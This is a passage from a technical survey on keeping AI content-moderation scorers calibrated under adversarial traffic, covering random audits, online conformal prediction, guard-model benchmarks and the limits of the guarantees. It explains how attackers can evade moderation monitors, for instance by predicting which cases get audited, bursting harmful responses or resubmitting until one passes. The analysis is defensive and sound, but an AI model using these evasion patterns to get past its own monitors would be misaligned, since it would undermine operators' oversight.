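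These results concern whether predictions are right or wrong, not whether they are calibrated, but they show that blocking responses to learn their labels leads to unnecessary blocks. An operator that can label a response without blocking it avoids them.

### Random audits

An *audit* sends a case for labelling whether or not the operator blocks it. Suppose the scorer audits each case with probability $e$, the *audit rate*, independently of everything else. It then multiplies the label's effect by $1/e$, so that each audited case also represents the unlabelled cases.

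In Foster's algorithm with full labels, a harmful case in the bucket from 0.3 to 0.4 raises the tally over(4) by 0.6. At an audit rate of 1 percent, each audited case gets a weight of 100, so the same case raises over(4) by 60 if the scorer audits it and by 0 otherwise, which still averages 0.6. The scorer chooses buckets from these weighted tallies as before. The weights are never negative, so the signs of the tallies follow the same rules and a suitable pair of neighbouring buckets still exists.

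Foster's proof needs two changes. The first concerns the growth of the squared tallies. The algorithm's choice of probabilities cancels the part of the expected change that depends on the size of the tallies, and this still works because the weighted steps are correct on average. What remains is the average squared step. If the unweighted step is $d$, the weighted one is $d/e$ with probability $e$ and 0 otherwise, so its average square is

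$$e\left(\frac de\right)^2=\frac{d^2}{e}\le\frac1e.$$

The expected sum of squared excesses is therefore at most $T/e$ instead of $T$, and the weighted excesses of the $m$ buckets add up to at most $\sqrt{mT/e}$ in expectation. Measuring from the midpoints of the buckets adds $T/(2m)$, as before.

The second change is needed because the tallies are now estimates. In a bucket with $n_i$ cases, the difference between the weighted and the true total of outcomes minus scores is zero on average, and its variance is at most $n_i(1-e)/e$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected sizes of these differences add up to at most $\sqrt{mT(1-e)/e}$ over all buckets. Together this gives

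$$\mathbb E[\text{calibration error}]\;\le\;2\sqrt{\frac{mT}{e}}+\frac{T}{2m}.$$

The bound holds even against an adaptive adversary that learns after each round whether the scorer audited the case. The bound is smallest at $m=(eT/4)^{1/3}$. The results for a million cases follow.

| Audit rate | Expected labels | Best number of buckets | Bound on average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.015 |
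| 10% | 100,000 | 29 | 0.051 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 14 | 0.11 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 6 | 0.24 |

(The first row uses Foster's original bound, since the estimation error disappears if the scorer audits everything.)

With the best number of buckets, the bound on the average is about $2.4/(eT)^{1/3}$, so it depends only on the expected number of labels, $eT$. The bound is 0.11 for 10,000 labels spread over a million cases, and 0.07 for a scorer that handles only 10,000 cases and labels them all. The fully labelled algorithm in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (2010) has an average error of order $\sqrt{m/T}$ with $m$ buckets, the same dependence on buckets and labels as in Foster's first term. To get back to 0.015 with audits, an operator needs about four million labels, which means 400 million cases at an audit rate of 1 percent.

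Fewer labels also force the scorer to use coarser scores. With 14 equal buckets, the lowest covers risks from 0 to 7.1 percent, so the scorer can't distinguish a risk of 0.5 percent from one of 5 percent. An operator with a threshold of 1 percent would have to allow both or block both. Labels are also less informative when harm is rare. If one response in a thousand is harmful, 10,000 audits find about ten harmful responses.

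An operator may want to audit some cases more often than others, for example by labelling every blocked response and 1 percent of the rest. The proof still holds if the scorer weights each label by 1 divided by that case's audit rate. The scores of blocked responses then become more reliable, but the worst-case bound hardly changes if 98 percent of the traffic passes, because the rarely labelled cases contribute most of the error.

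### Keeping the audit coin secret

The adversary must not be able to predict which cases the scorer will audit. If it can, it makes those cases harmless and the rest harmful. With a million cases and an audit rate of 1 percent, all 10,000 audited responses are then labelled harmless while the other 990,000 are harmful, and the scorer detects no more of the harm than one that never labels the responses it allows.

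Several convenient ways of choosing cases for review fail this condition. Auditing every hundredth response fails if a user can count them. Choosing cases by a known function of their text fails because an attacker can rewrite a request until the function doesn't select it. If reviewers work only on weekdays and sample only from the current day's traffic, an attacker can wait for the weekend. Sampling at random from the whole week's traffic, after the responses have been written, avoids that problem.

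If reviewers skip the audited cases that they find hard to judge, the labelled cases are no longer a random sample, even though the audited cases were chosen at random. The operator can correct for this only if it knows how likely each case was to be skipped.

### Sets of labels instead of scores

Another line of research, *conformal prediction*, aims for less than a calibrated probability. It turns a classifier's output into a set of candidate labels and makes a guarantee about *coverage*, the fraction of cases whose true label is in the set. For a prompt that is probably safe but might ask for help with fraud, the set could contain "safe" and "malicious use". The usual version sets its threshold on labelled data and assumes that future cases resemble that data.

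*Online conformal prediction* adjusts the threshold as outcomes arrive. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced a widely used method, adaptive conformal inference, which makes future sets larger after a set leaves out the true label and smaller otherwise.

A simplified version shows why no assumption about the data is necessary. Let a number $w$ control the size of the set, so that the set contains every label if $w$ is at least 1 and is empty if $w$ is below 0. The target is to leave out the true label in 10 percent of cases. With a step size of $\gamma$, the algorithm raises $w$ by $0.9\gamma$ after each failure and lowers it by $0.1\gamma$ after each success. A full set never fails and an empty set always does, so $w$ can't move beyond 0 or 1 by more than one step. Its total movement over $T$ cases is $\gamma$ times the number of failures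 minus $0.1T$, so

$$\bigl|\text{failures}-0.1\,T\bigr|\le\frac{1+\gamma}{\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.01$ and 10,000 cases, coverage is guaranteed to be within about one percentage point of 90 percent. The guarantee requires no randomness and holds even if the adversary knows every set in advance.

The Oakes–Dawid adversary can't stop an algorithm from reaching its target coverage, because coverage is a single average over all cases. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee of Gibbs and Candès, which is an average of this kind, as weaker than the guarantee for data without distribution shifts. An algorithm can reach 90 percent coverage by outputting every possible label in nine cases out of ten and no labels in the tenth. In moderation, the guarantee is especially weak if harm is rare. If 2 percent of responses are harmful, an algorithm that always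 outputs "harmless" has 98 percent coverage but is wrong on every harmful response.

Adaptive conformal inference also needs to know after every case whether its prediction set contained the true label, so it doesn't handle missing labels on its own.

### Predicting or querying

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting in which the algorithm gets no feedback on whether any of its prediction sets was right. For each case, it either outputs a set or requests the label, but not both. This fits a system in which an automatic monitor handles most inputs and passes the rest to a person.

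The OCPQ algorithm chooses from a list of $K$ widths between 0 and 1. A set of width $w$ contains every label whose classifier probability is within $w$ of the highest. Suppose the classifier gives a prompt probabilities of 0.50 for "safe", 0.35 for "malicious use", 0.12 for "privacy" and 0.03 for "misinformation". Width 0 gives only "safe", width 0.2 adds "malicious use", and width 0.4 adds "privacy".

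The algorithm rates each width $w$ by the reward its set earns. The reward is $1-w(1-\beta)$ if the set contains the true label and 0 otherwise, where $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the operator picks. A set that contains the label therefore earns at least $\beta$, and more if it is narrower.

1. With probability $e$, the algorithm queries the label and outputs no set. It works out the reward $R$ that each width would have earned and adds $1-(1-R)/e$ to that width's running estimate.
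2. Otherwise, it draws a width with probability proportional to $\exp(\eta\times\text{estimate})$, where $\eta$ is a small constant, and outputs the set. It learns nothing and adds 1 to every estimate.

The estimates are correct on average, because

$$(1-e)\cdot1+e\left(1-\frac{1-R}{e}\right)=R.$$

Suppose $\beta=0.75$ and $e=0.05$, and a query shows that the example's true label is "malicious use". The estimates change as follows.

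| Width | Reward | Change in estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −19 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | −1 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | −2 |
| 1 | 0.75 | −4 |

Width 0 falls far behind because it left out the true label. Width 0.2 gains on all the others because it was the narrowest width that included the label.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the algorithm's expected regret, compared with the best fixed width, is at most

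$$\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+eT+\frac{\eta T}{e}.$$

The first term comes from learning which width is best, the second from the rounds used for queries, and the third from noise in the estimates. With $e=T^{-1/3}$ and $\eta=T^{-2/3}\sqrt{\ln K}$, the total is $T^{2/3}(2\sqrt{\ln K}+1)$.

A limit on regret also guarantees coverage. Width 1 always includes the true label and earns $\beta$ each time, so the best fixed width earns at least $\beta T$. The algorithm's own reward is therefore at least $\beta T$ minus its regret. Since it earns at most 1 per round, and only if the set contains the true label, its expected coverage is at least

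$$\beta-\frac{2\sqrt{\ln K}+1}{T^{1/3}}.$$

With six widths and a million cases, coverage is at least $\beta-0.037$, and the algorithm queries about 10,000 labels. The coverage bound counts every queried case as a failure, since the algorithm gives no set for it. However, nothing limits the size of the sets. If the true label is always the one the classifier ranks as least likely, only sets containing every label can reach the target.

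No algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $T^{2/3}$ in this setting unless $\beta=1$, in which case full sets are already optimal. Skalse and colleagues also show that, for a fixed number of queries, varying the query rate $e$ can't improve their bound, because the bound contains the average of $1/e$. For example, replacing a constant rate of 1 percent with 0.5 percent for half the cases and 1.5 percent for the other half raises this average from 100 to 133. Varying the rate may still help in practice if the cases follow a pattern.

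Coverage often exceeds the guarantee, but the prediction sets are then larger than the operator wanted. An adaptive version of OCPQ therefore estimates its past coverage from the queried outcomes and adjusts $\beta$ in stages, each twice as long as the last. If the target is 0.90 and the estimate so far is 0.95, it uses $\beta=0.85$ in the next stage.

### A test on adversarial prompts

Skalse and colleagues tested OCPQ on WildGuardMix, a collection of labelled prompts that includes both plain requests and adversarial rewrites meant to get past a safeguard. They sorted the prompts into 14 classes, one for safe prompts and 13 for different risks. They trained the base classifier, a small language model called DistilBERT, on 10,719 plain prompts and no adversarial ones. On a separate test set, its accuracy was 0.785 on plain prompts and 0.591 on adversarial ones.

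The algorithm then ran on 8,584 plain prompts and, separately, on 6,404 adversarial ones. It requested labels for about 5 percent of each group, roughly 420 and 345 prompts. Coverage stayed above the theoretical bound in both cases, but adversarial prompts needed larger prediction sets.

With $\beta=0.75$ on the adversarial prompts, increasing the number of widths from 8 to 64 reduced the average set from 5.75 labels to 2.99, while coverage fell from 0.776 to 0.721. That is still well above the formula's guarantee for 64 widths, which is only about 0.48. But a set of three labels often leaves the decision open, because an operator can act directly on a set only if "safe" is the only label in it or isn't in it.

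Adaptive conformal inference, which received every label and a calibration set of 2,141 plain prompts, produced smaller sets than OCPQ at similar coverage. Skalse and colleagues consider the difference surprisingly small, given that OCPQ received about a twentieth of the labels.

This is evidence that sparse labels can be enough after a large shift in the data, but the experiment didn't test an adversary who reacts. Each run went through the prompts in random order, so the mixture didn't change during a run. The guarantee also covers only oblivious adversaries, such as someone with a prepared file of prompts. In addition, the experiment classified prompts, but an operator that moderates responses needs to know what the model wrote, which may be a harmless refusal of a harmful prompt.

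### Learning from users' reactions

Missing labels matter less if users give feedback on the system's actions. In *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, Lee, Jung and Park (2025) study a language model that either answers a question or replies "I don't know". A user rates each answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the operator wants no more than a given fraction of the answers to be wrong.

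The system answers if its confidence reaches a threshold, which the algorithm draws from a list of $H$ candidates. One rating gives information about many of them. If the confidence is 0.7 and the system answers, every threshold up to 0.7 would have led to the same answer, so the rating applies to all of them. If it abstains, every threshold above 0.7 would also have led it to abstain. Sharing feedback across thresholds in this way gives regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln H}$ over $T$ questions, the same as with full feedback. Without sharing, the bound is $\sqrt{TH\ln H}$. For 30,000 questions and 1,000 thresholds, these rates are about 460 and 14,400, ignoring constants.

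The theorem covers an adaptive adversary, which Lee and colleagues simulated with a second language model that had access to the system's past decisions. This model first submitted only hard questions, which made the system abstain more often. It then mixed hard questions on which the system was overconfident with easy ones on which it was underconfident. The share of wrong answers still stayed below the 20 percent target.

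In other tests, the error rate exceeded the target. When 80 percent of the questions came from the harder of two datasets, 13.8 percent of GPT-5.4's answers were wrong, against a target of 10 percent. The error rate was 16 to 21 percent on the harder dataset and 5 to 7 percent on the easier one, regardless of how the two were mixed. The guarantee applies to the sequence as a whole, so one group of questions can have about twice the target rate.

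*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) studies a related form of feedback, in which the learner sees the true label whenever the predicted set contains it. Earlier work on such partial feedback assumed independent data from a fixed distribution.

These methods rely on informative feedback about each answer or successful set. A moderated chatbot seldom gets such feedback, because most users don't rate responses and an attacker who has obtained harmful instructions may well give them a thumbs-up.

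### Late labels

If labels arrive at most $n$ rounds late, Skalse and colleagues run $n$ copies of OCPQ in rotation. With $n=3$, the first copy handles cases 1, 4, 7 and so on, and each copy has its label by the time of its next turn. Each copy handles only $T/n$ cases, so the bound on the total regret becomes

$$n\left(\frac Tn\right)^{2/3}\bigl(2\sqrt{\ln K}+1\bigr)=n^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}\bigl(2\sqrt{\ln K}+1\bigr).$$

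The same rotation works for audited calibration and increases the error bound by the same factor of $n^{1/3}$, because the combined calibration error is at most the sum of the copies' errors.

The delay is measured in cases, so a service that scores 10,000 responses an hour and gets its labels a day later has a delay of 240,000, which multiplies the bound by 62. With six widths and a million cases, the possible loss of coverage would rise from 0.037 to more than 1, so the bound would guarantee nothing. With a billion cases, it would be about 0.23. Rotation is wasteful because no copy learns from the labels that the others receive, and a method that shares them might do better. But no method can react to a new attack before its first labels arrive, so in this example attackers have a full day in which every harmful response goes out with its old score.

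### Wrong labels

If reviewers make mistakes, the scorer becomes calibrated to their labels instead of the true outcomes. Suppose reviewers would mislabel a fraction $f$ of all cases. Each mislabelled case changes the total of outcomes minus scores by 1, so the average calibration error against the true outcomes is at most $f$ higher than the error against the labels.

With rare harm, even a small $f$ can distort the scores badly. Suppose 2 percent of responses are harmful, and reviewers miss 10 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flag 5 percent of the harmless ones. They then label

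$$0.02\times0.90+0.98\times0.05=0.067$$

of the responses harmful, more than three times the true share. A scorer that matches these labels gives an average score of 6.7 percent. An operator that knows both error rates can correct for them by replacing each label $\ell$, which is 0 or 1, with

$$\frac{\ell-0.05}{1-0.05-0.10}.$$

This equals 1 on average for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. The correction fails if the error rates vary from case to case in ways the operator doesn't know about. An attacker can cause this by submitting responses that reviewers tend to misjudge.

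Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, allow an arbitrary pattern of errors in the feedback on whether each prediction set contained the true label. Falsely reporting that a set missed the label makes later sets too large, and falsely reporting that it contained the label makes them too small. Wang and colleagues show how such errors weaken the coverage guarantee and propose two remedies. One uses known properties of the threshold to filter out suspicious reports, and the other compensates for the damage. In their experiments, both remedies improved coverage and produced smaller sets than standard methods.

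Sometimes a case has no single correct label. In *Partial Feedback Online Learning*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) study cases with several acceptable labels, of which the learner sees only one. The learner is not told whether its own prediction was also acceptable. Unless the acceptable labels follow a fixed set of rules, regret can grow in proportion to $T$ even if the learner has only two rules to choose from. A moderation service can avoid this by defining the outcome as the label a randomly assigned reviewer gives. A calibrated score of 0.3 then means that reviewers label 30 percent of such responses harmful, so the score also reflects disagreement among reviewers.

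### Passing hard cases to a stronger judge

Human labels are expensive, so operators also use a stronger model as a judge. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, combine a cheap probe, which scores every input from the monitored model's internal activations, with a large language model that judges only some of them. A common rule sends the judge the inputs on which the probe is least certain. Pona and colleagues instead train a second probe to predict how much the judge would improve the score, measured as

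$$P_{\text{judge}}(\text{correct label})-P_{\text{probe}}(\text{correct label}).$$

The two rules can disagree. In one example, the probe correctly scored a routine wrist-scan report 0.05 for being high-stakes, while the judge scored it almost 1. The uncertainty rule would have called the judge and made the result worse.

Pona and colleagues used held-out labelled data to set the threshold for calling the judge, so that the share of inputs sent to the judge stays within a budget with 90 percent confidence. At a budget of 35 percent, their method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than the uncertainty rule. With a weak judge, which was often worse than the probe, few calls were worth making. The guarantee assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out data, so it doesn't cover an attacker who changes the traffic. The test sets also contained equal numbers of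 high-stakes and low-stakes inputs, unlike ordinary traffic.

A cascade of this kind still needs random audits. It never checks inputs on which the second probe predicts no improvement, so an attack that causes both probes to err goes unnoticed, as it would if the operator reviewed only blocked responses.

The two methods work well together, however. Let $\hat y_t$ be the automatic verdict on case $t$, which is 0 or 1, and let people audit a random fraction $e$ of the cases. For every case, the scorer adds $\hat y_t-v$ to its record at score $v$. For an audited case, it also adds the correction $(y_t-\hat y_t)/e$. The record is still right on average, but now only the automatic system's mistakes produce large steps. If the verdict is wrong on a fraction $f$ of the cases, the proof for random audits gives

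$$\mathbb E[\text{calibration error}]\le\sqrt{mT\Bigl(1+\frac fe\Bigr)}+\sqrt{\frac{mTf}{e}}+\frac{T}{2m}.$$

(The corrections can make over($m$) or under(1) positive, which never happens with full labels. In that case the scorer uses the top or the bottom bucket until the tally is no longer positive.)

Lee and colleagues report that their automatic judge agreed with human annotators on 91.69 percent of about 4,300 answers to questions. If a moderation judge were wrong on 8 percent of a million cases, and people audited 1 percent of the cases, the bound on the average calibration error with 31 buckets would be about 0.05, compared with 0.11 without the judge. An attacker who finds the kinds of cases the judge gets wrong can raise its error rate, $f$, but even if every verdict were wrong, the bound would rise only to about 0.11.

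## Moderating model outputs: measured calibration and the limits of the guarantee

Guard models are poorly calibrated even on fixed test sets. In a recent comparison of 13 of them, the gap between confidence and accuracy averaged about 9 to 26 percentage points, depending on the model. With enough labels, an online recalibration layer can narrow such gaps even if an adversary picks the cases. But the guarantee only limits the total calibration error over many cases, so a moderator of model outputs can satisfy it and still let most harmful responses through.

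### Prompts and responses

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of the 13 guard models on seven public datasets. Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest average, 8.75 percent. Four of the datasets contain only prompts and three contain responses. Averaging the results separately for each group gives different rankings, as the results for these seven models illustrate.

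| Guard model | ECE, prompts | ECE, responses | ECE, all seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 10.1% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 7.5% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.9% | 6.9% | 10.9% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 15.8% | 6.5% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 17.6% | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 13.2% | 28.6% | 19.8% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 38.5% | 8.8% | 25.8% |

The smaller Granite Guardian has the worst overall average mainly because of one set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words (for example, "how to kill a mosquito"). The model classified only 28 percent of these prompts correctly. On responses, it is better calibrated than Llama Guard 3, so an operator who scores outputs could easily choose the wrong model by relying on the overall average.

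A response's score can also depend too much on the prompt. Lek and colleagues built 250 pairs, each with the same safe response attached to a safe prompt and to an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, Qwen3Guard labeled the response unsafe 42 percentage points more often, WildGuard 31 points and LLaDA-Guard 6 points. The labels from ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which have separate instructions for prompts and responses, hardly changed. If a guard model gives high scores to polite refusals of harmful requests, those refusals share a bucket with harmful responses, and a recalibration layer will lower the score for both.

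Older guard models had similar problems. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* reports that nine of them had average ECEs of 14.4 to 28.5 percent on prompts and 11.4 to 28.0 percent on responses. The two studies used different datasets, so the lower figures in the newer one don't establish that calibration has improved. The older study also found that calibration depends on which language model wrote the response. For answers to jailbreak prompts, the first Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5 percent when Llama 2 wrote them and 49.4 percent when a model called Solar did. An operator who switches language models therefore has to measure the guard's calibration again, even if the guard stays the same.

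### Temperature scaling

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as moderators on seven benchmarks, with about 200 items from each and roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. The models are about two years old or older, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. The test also only partly concerns model outputs, since one benchmark consists of prompt-response pairs and most of the others contain prompts or short statements.

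All six models were overconfident. *Temperature scaling* corrects this by dividing the log-odds of every score by one number, the temperature $\theta$:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{1}{\theta}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $\theta=6$, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.68 and a score of 0.01 becomes 0.32. The order of the scores doesn't change and a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5, so a model that flags everything above 0.5 makes the same decisions as before.

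Hu fitted a temperature for each model on a random half of the items and measured the ECE on the other half. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and they reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The ECE fell from 0.198 to 0.035 for Mistral-7B, and from 0.368 to a still large 0.118 for Llama-3.1-8B.

This is an easy test because both halves came from the same pool. In the older study of guard models, the researchers fitted each temperature on a single dataset of prompts and applied it to the others, with much less success. The average ECE of Llama Guard 3 on prompts stayed at 16.1 percent, and that of MD-Judge, a response classifier, rose from 11.4 to 14.5 percent.

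A low ECE also doesn't imply good moderation. Among the five models that Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, 0.127, yet it missed 54 percent of the harmful items. (Hu left out a sixth model, Qwen2.5-32B, which had an ECE of 0.126, because it ran under different conditions.) OLMo's ECE was the lowest of the five because its confidence was closest to its accuracy, which was 68 percent across all items. Its ECE was 0.310 on harmful items alone and 0.063 on harmless ones. Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite problem, with an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones, because it flagged 85 percent of the harmless items. Temperature scaling doesn't correct either model's mistakes.

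### Unfinished responses and unfamiliar data

A moderator that stops a response early has to estimate how likely it is to become unsafe, since the same first few words can lead to a refusal or to harmful instructions. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) had a language model begin a response, sampled 16 continuations, and used the share that were unsafe as the risk. It then trained a guard model to predict this share from the probabilities the language model gave to possible next tokens. After ten tokens, the guard model's expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.007 and 0.099 across nine combinations of three language models and three sets of prompts. It had the lowest ECE in eight of the nine, and a rival called ShieldHead did slightly better in the other.

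These figures are much lower than those for ordinary guard models, but they measure agreement with a different target. An automatic judge, which Huang and colleagues also trained, decided which continuations were unsafe. On a human-labeled test set, it was right 94 percent of the time and wrongly flagged 5.8 percent of safe responses. If it made errors at that rate in traffic where one response in a thousand is harmful, it would label about 5.9 percent of all responses unsafe. A guard model that matched the judge perfectly would then overstate the risk almost sixtyfold.

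ProbGuard also did well against prepared attacks. Huang and colleagues used six known methods of getting a model to answer harmful requests, and at most 1 percent of attempts with each method succeeded against the largest version. But these methods attack the language model, and the test didn't include an opponent who watches ProbGuard's decisions and adapts.

In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) studied services where privacy rules forbid people to read the traffic. They trained a second model to estimate the probability that a guard model's decision is correct, and tested it each time on a dataset it had not seen in training. The best average ECE across 13 datasets was 0.206, compared with 0.307 for trusting every decision of the same guard model. These ECEs are not directly comparable with those in the table above, because the probabilities concern the guard's correctness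 rather than harm, but they show how poorly a learned probability can transfer to new data. Faulkner and colleagues advise operators to use the scores to rank decisions, not as estimates of accuracy.

These studies all used fixed sets of examples, so an adaptive adversary could cause a larger calibration error than any of the ECEs they measured. An online guarantee puts an upper limit on that error, but several features of moderation make the limit less useful than it looks.

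### Rare harm

If 1,000 of a million responses are harmful, a constant score of 0.001 is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold above 0.001 misses every harmful response. Always scoring 0 gives a total calibration error of only 1,000, or 0.001 per case. Foster's algorithm with 100 buckets guarantees an error of at most 0.015 per case, a bound that scores unrelated to harm could also meet.

Scores calibrated on a balanced test set can also be wrong after deployment, where harmful responses may be much rarer. Suppose a score of 0.9 is calibrated on a benchmark where half the items are harmful, and the guard model scores harmful and harmless responses in the same way after deployment. If only one response in a thousand is harmful, the odds of harm at that score fall from 9 to 9/999, so its true risk is about 0.9 percent. When LLaDA-Guard converts its comparison of the two labels into a probability,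 it assumes they are equally likely in advance. An operator who knows the share of harmful traffic can correct the odds, but an attacker can change that share.

Hu's measurements of four guard models on six of the benchmarks show how differently the models would perform at this rate. The last column assumes that their error rates stay the same.

| Guard model | ECE | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged | Harmful share of flagged responses if 1 in 1,000 is harmful |
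|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 7B | 0.076 | 16.7% | 18.7% | 0.4% |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.092 | 10.9% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.155 | 34.5% | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.178 | 50.2% | 3.8% | 1.3% |

The two best-calibrated models would flag the most harmless responses. Their figures may also overstate their performance, because each was trained on data that overlaps with one of the benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 would flag 655 harmful responses, miss another 345, and flag about 48,000 harmless ones.

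An operator therefore needs to measure misses and wrongful blocks in addition to calibration, on traffic with a realistic share of harm. Misses are hard to count. If Llama Guard 3 allows about 951,000 responses and 345 of them are harmful, a random audit of 10,000 will find about four. Auditing the more suspicious responses at a higher rate can find more misses with the same number of labels. If 300 of the 345 misses are among the 50,000 allowed responses with the highest raw scores, and the operator uses half of its 10,000 labels on that group and half on the rest, it will find about 30.

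### Small buckets

Blocking decisions often depend on the highest scores, and when harm is rare, few cases receive those scores. The per-bucket bound in Foster's proof allows a bucket to be wrong every time if it holds fewer than about 1,000 of a million cases. For example, a scorer could give a score of 0.995 to 400 responses, all harmless. Every block at that score would be a mistake, but those 400 cases would add only 0.0004 to the average calibration error.

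Merging the top buckets gives each remaining bucket more cases. An operator who blocks everything above 0.5 doesn't need to distinguish 0.93 from 0.98, so they can use one wide bucket for high scores and keep narrow ones near the threshold.

The operator can also check a bucket directly by having reviewers label a random sample of its cases after the scorer has filled it. With a sample of 185 cases, the harm frequency in the sample is within 0.1 of the frequency in the whole bucket with at least 95 percent probability. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, and it holds however the adversary chose the cases, because the bucket's contents are fixed before anyone draws the sample. The result covers only past cases, and the harm frequency in the bucket's next hundred responses may be quite different.

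### Bursts

Calibration error doesn't depend on the order of the cases, so a long run of good scores can make up for a short run of bad ones. Take Foster's algorithm with 100 buckets, and suppose that the first 900,000 responses are harmless and all get the lowest score, 0.005. Each lowers the tally over(1) by 0.01, which brings it to −9,000. An attack then begins, and every response is harmful. Each raises over(1) by 0.99, and the scorer can stay in the bottom bucket until the tally is positive. It can therefore give about 9,090 harmful responses in a row a score of 0.005. At the end of the attack, 1 percent of the cases in the bucket have been harmful, which is the bucket's upper edge, so the calibration guarantee still holds.

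A recalibration layer limits this to one range of raw scores, because it keeps separate tallies for each range. The attacker then needs harmful responses that the base classifier scores as safe, but if the attacker can produce them, the layer will adjust just as slowly.

Restarting the scorer every 10,000 cases shortens the longest possible run to about 100, but it weakens the guarantee because the scorer has to start learning again in each period. With 100 buckets, the bound on the average error is 0.105 in each period, compared with 0.015 over a million cases without restarts.

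The operator could instead leave the scorer running and add a separate alarm. Suppose the operator audits 1 percent of the responses scored 0.005, which gives 100 labels for every 10,000 such responses, and the alarm goes off when four or more of the 100 are harmful. If the score is right, this will happen in about one period in 600. If an attack makes 5 percent of the responses harmful, it will happen about three times in four. The alarm won't reliably detect an attack with only 50 harmful responses in 10,000, and it can't go off before the labels arrive.

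### Repeated submission

When scores near the threshold are random, a user can resubmit a harmful response until it gets through. For example, if an operator blocks scores above 0.4 and the scorer gives a harmful response 0.35 with probability 0.1 and 0.45 with probability 0.9, one submission has a 10 percent chance of getting through, but ten submissions have a 65 percent chance of at least one success. The calibration guarantee still holds because it counts each submission as a separate case. The scorer will raise the 0.35 score if enough harmful cases receive it, but the user needs only one success before then.

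Adding noise makes a smoothly calibrated score safer to act on, but it also widens this zone. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.01, noise let through one in six responses with a score of 0.04. An adversary who made ten such attempts would have an 84 percent chance of getting at least one response through.

Storing the first draw and reusing it for identical content removes the extra chances. But once a user gets a response through, they know the draw for every later copy, so it is no longer secret. If someone resubmits a harmful response with a stored score of 0.35 a thousand times, the gap at that score grows by 650, and the scorer can't correct it by drawing differently. The operator can instead treat all copies as a single case with a single label, and block every copy, whatever its score, once a reviewer finds the content harmful.

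Users can get around exact matching by changing a few words. A system could make its decisions predictable, for example by blocking whenever either possible score is above the threshold. This would remove the repeated chances, but also the protection that randomness gives against an adversary who knows the rule. Other controls are therefore needed. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends limits on how often a user can submit requests, monitoring for systematic probing, and human oversight of borderline cases.

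Language models add a source of randomness that the scorer doesn't control, because the same request can produce a different response each time. Suppose each response to a request is harmful with probability 0.02, independently of the others, and the scorer correctly scores each one 0.02. A user who sends the request 50 times has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one harmful response. An operator who considers a 2 percent risk acceptable may not have meant to accept the higher risk from repeated requests.

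The operator can instead treat a batch of 50 requests from one account as one case, with outcome 1 if any response in the batch is harmful. A calibrated score for the batch then includes the effect of repetition. But a million responses make only 20,000 batches, for which the bound from Foster's algorithm is 0.055 instead of 0.015. Users can also split their requests among several accounts.

### Policy changes

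A moderation policy can change while the responses stay the same. Ding and colleagues built a benchmark to test this, with five severity levels from benign to extreme. The strict policy accepts only benign items, the moderate policy also accepts the next level, and the loose policy accepts the three lowest levels. Half of the items are benign and the rest are spread evenly over the other four levels, so 50 percent of the same items are harmful under the strict policy, 37.5 percent under the moderate one and 25 percent under the loose one. A constant score of 0.5 would be calibrated under the strict policy but 0.25 too high under the loose one.

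Ding and colleagues measured classification with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the guard flags. They didn't measure calibration. On prompts, Qwen3Guard's F1 fell from 83.0 under the strict policy to 67.1 under the loose one, even though they chose a new threshold for each policy. Part of this drop is expected, because fewer items count as harmful under the loose policy and F1 tends to fall when harmful items are rarer. FlexGuard, their own model, predicts severity on a scale from 0 to 100, and its F1 fell only from 84.0 to 78.3 on the same items. So moving the threshold isn't always enough, because two responses that are equally likely to break the strict policy may differ greatly in severity.

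The online guarantee still holds after a policy change, but old labels can delay the scorer's adjustment to the new policy. Suppose the bucket from 0.2 to 0.3 has received 100,000 cases, 25 percent of them harmful, which puts its tally over(3) at −5,000. A stricter policy then makes 50 percent of such cases harmful. Each new case raises the tally by 0.2 on average, so the scorer can keep using a score of 0.25 for another 25,000 cases.

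Starting new tallies on the day of the change avoids this delay and amounts to running one calibrator for each version of the policy. If a million cases are split evenly among four versions, the bound on the calibration error rises from 15,000 to about 23,800.

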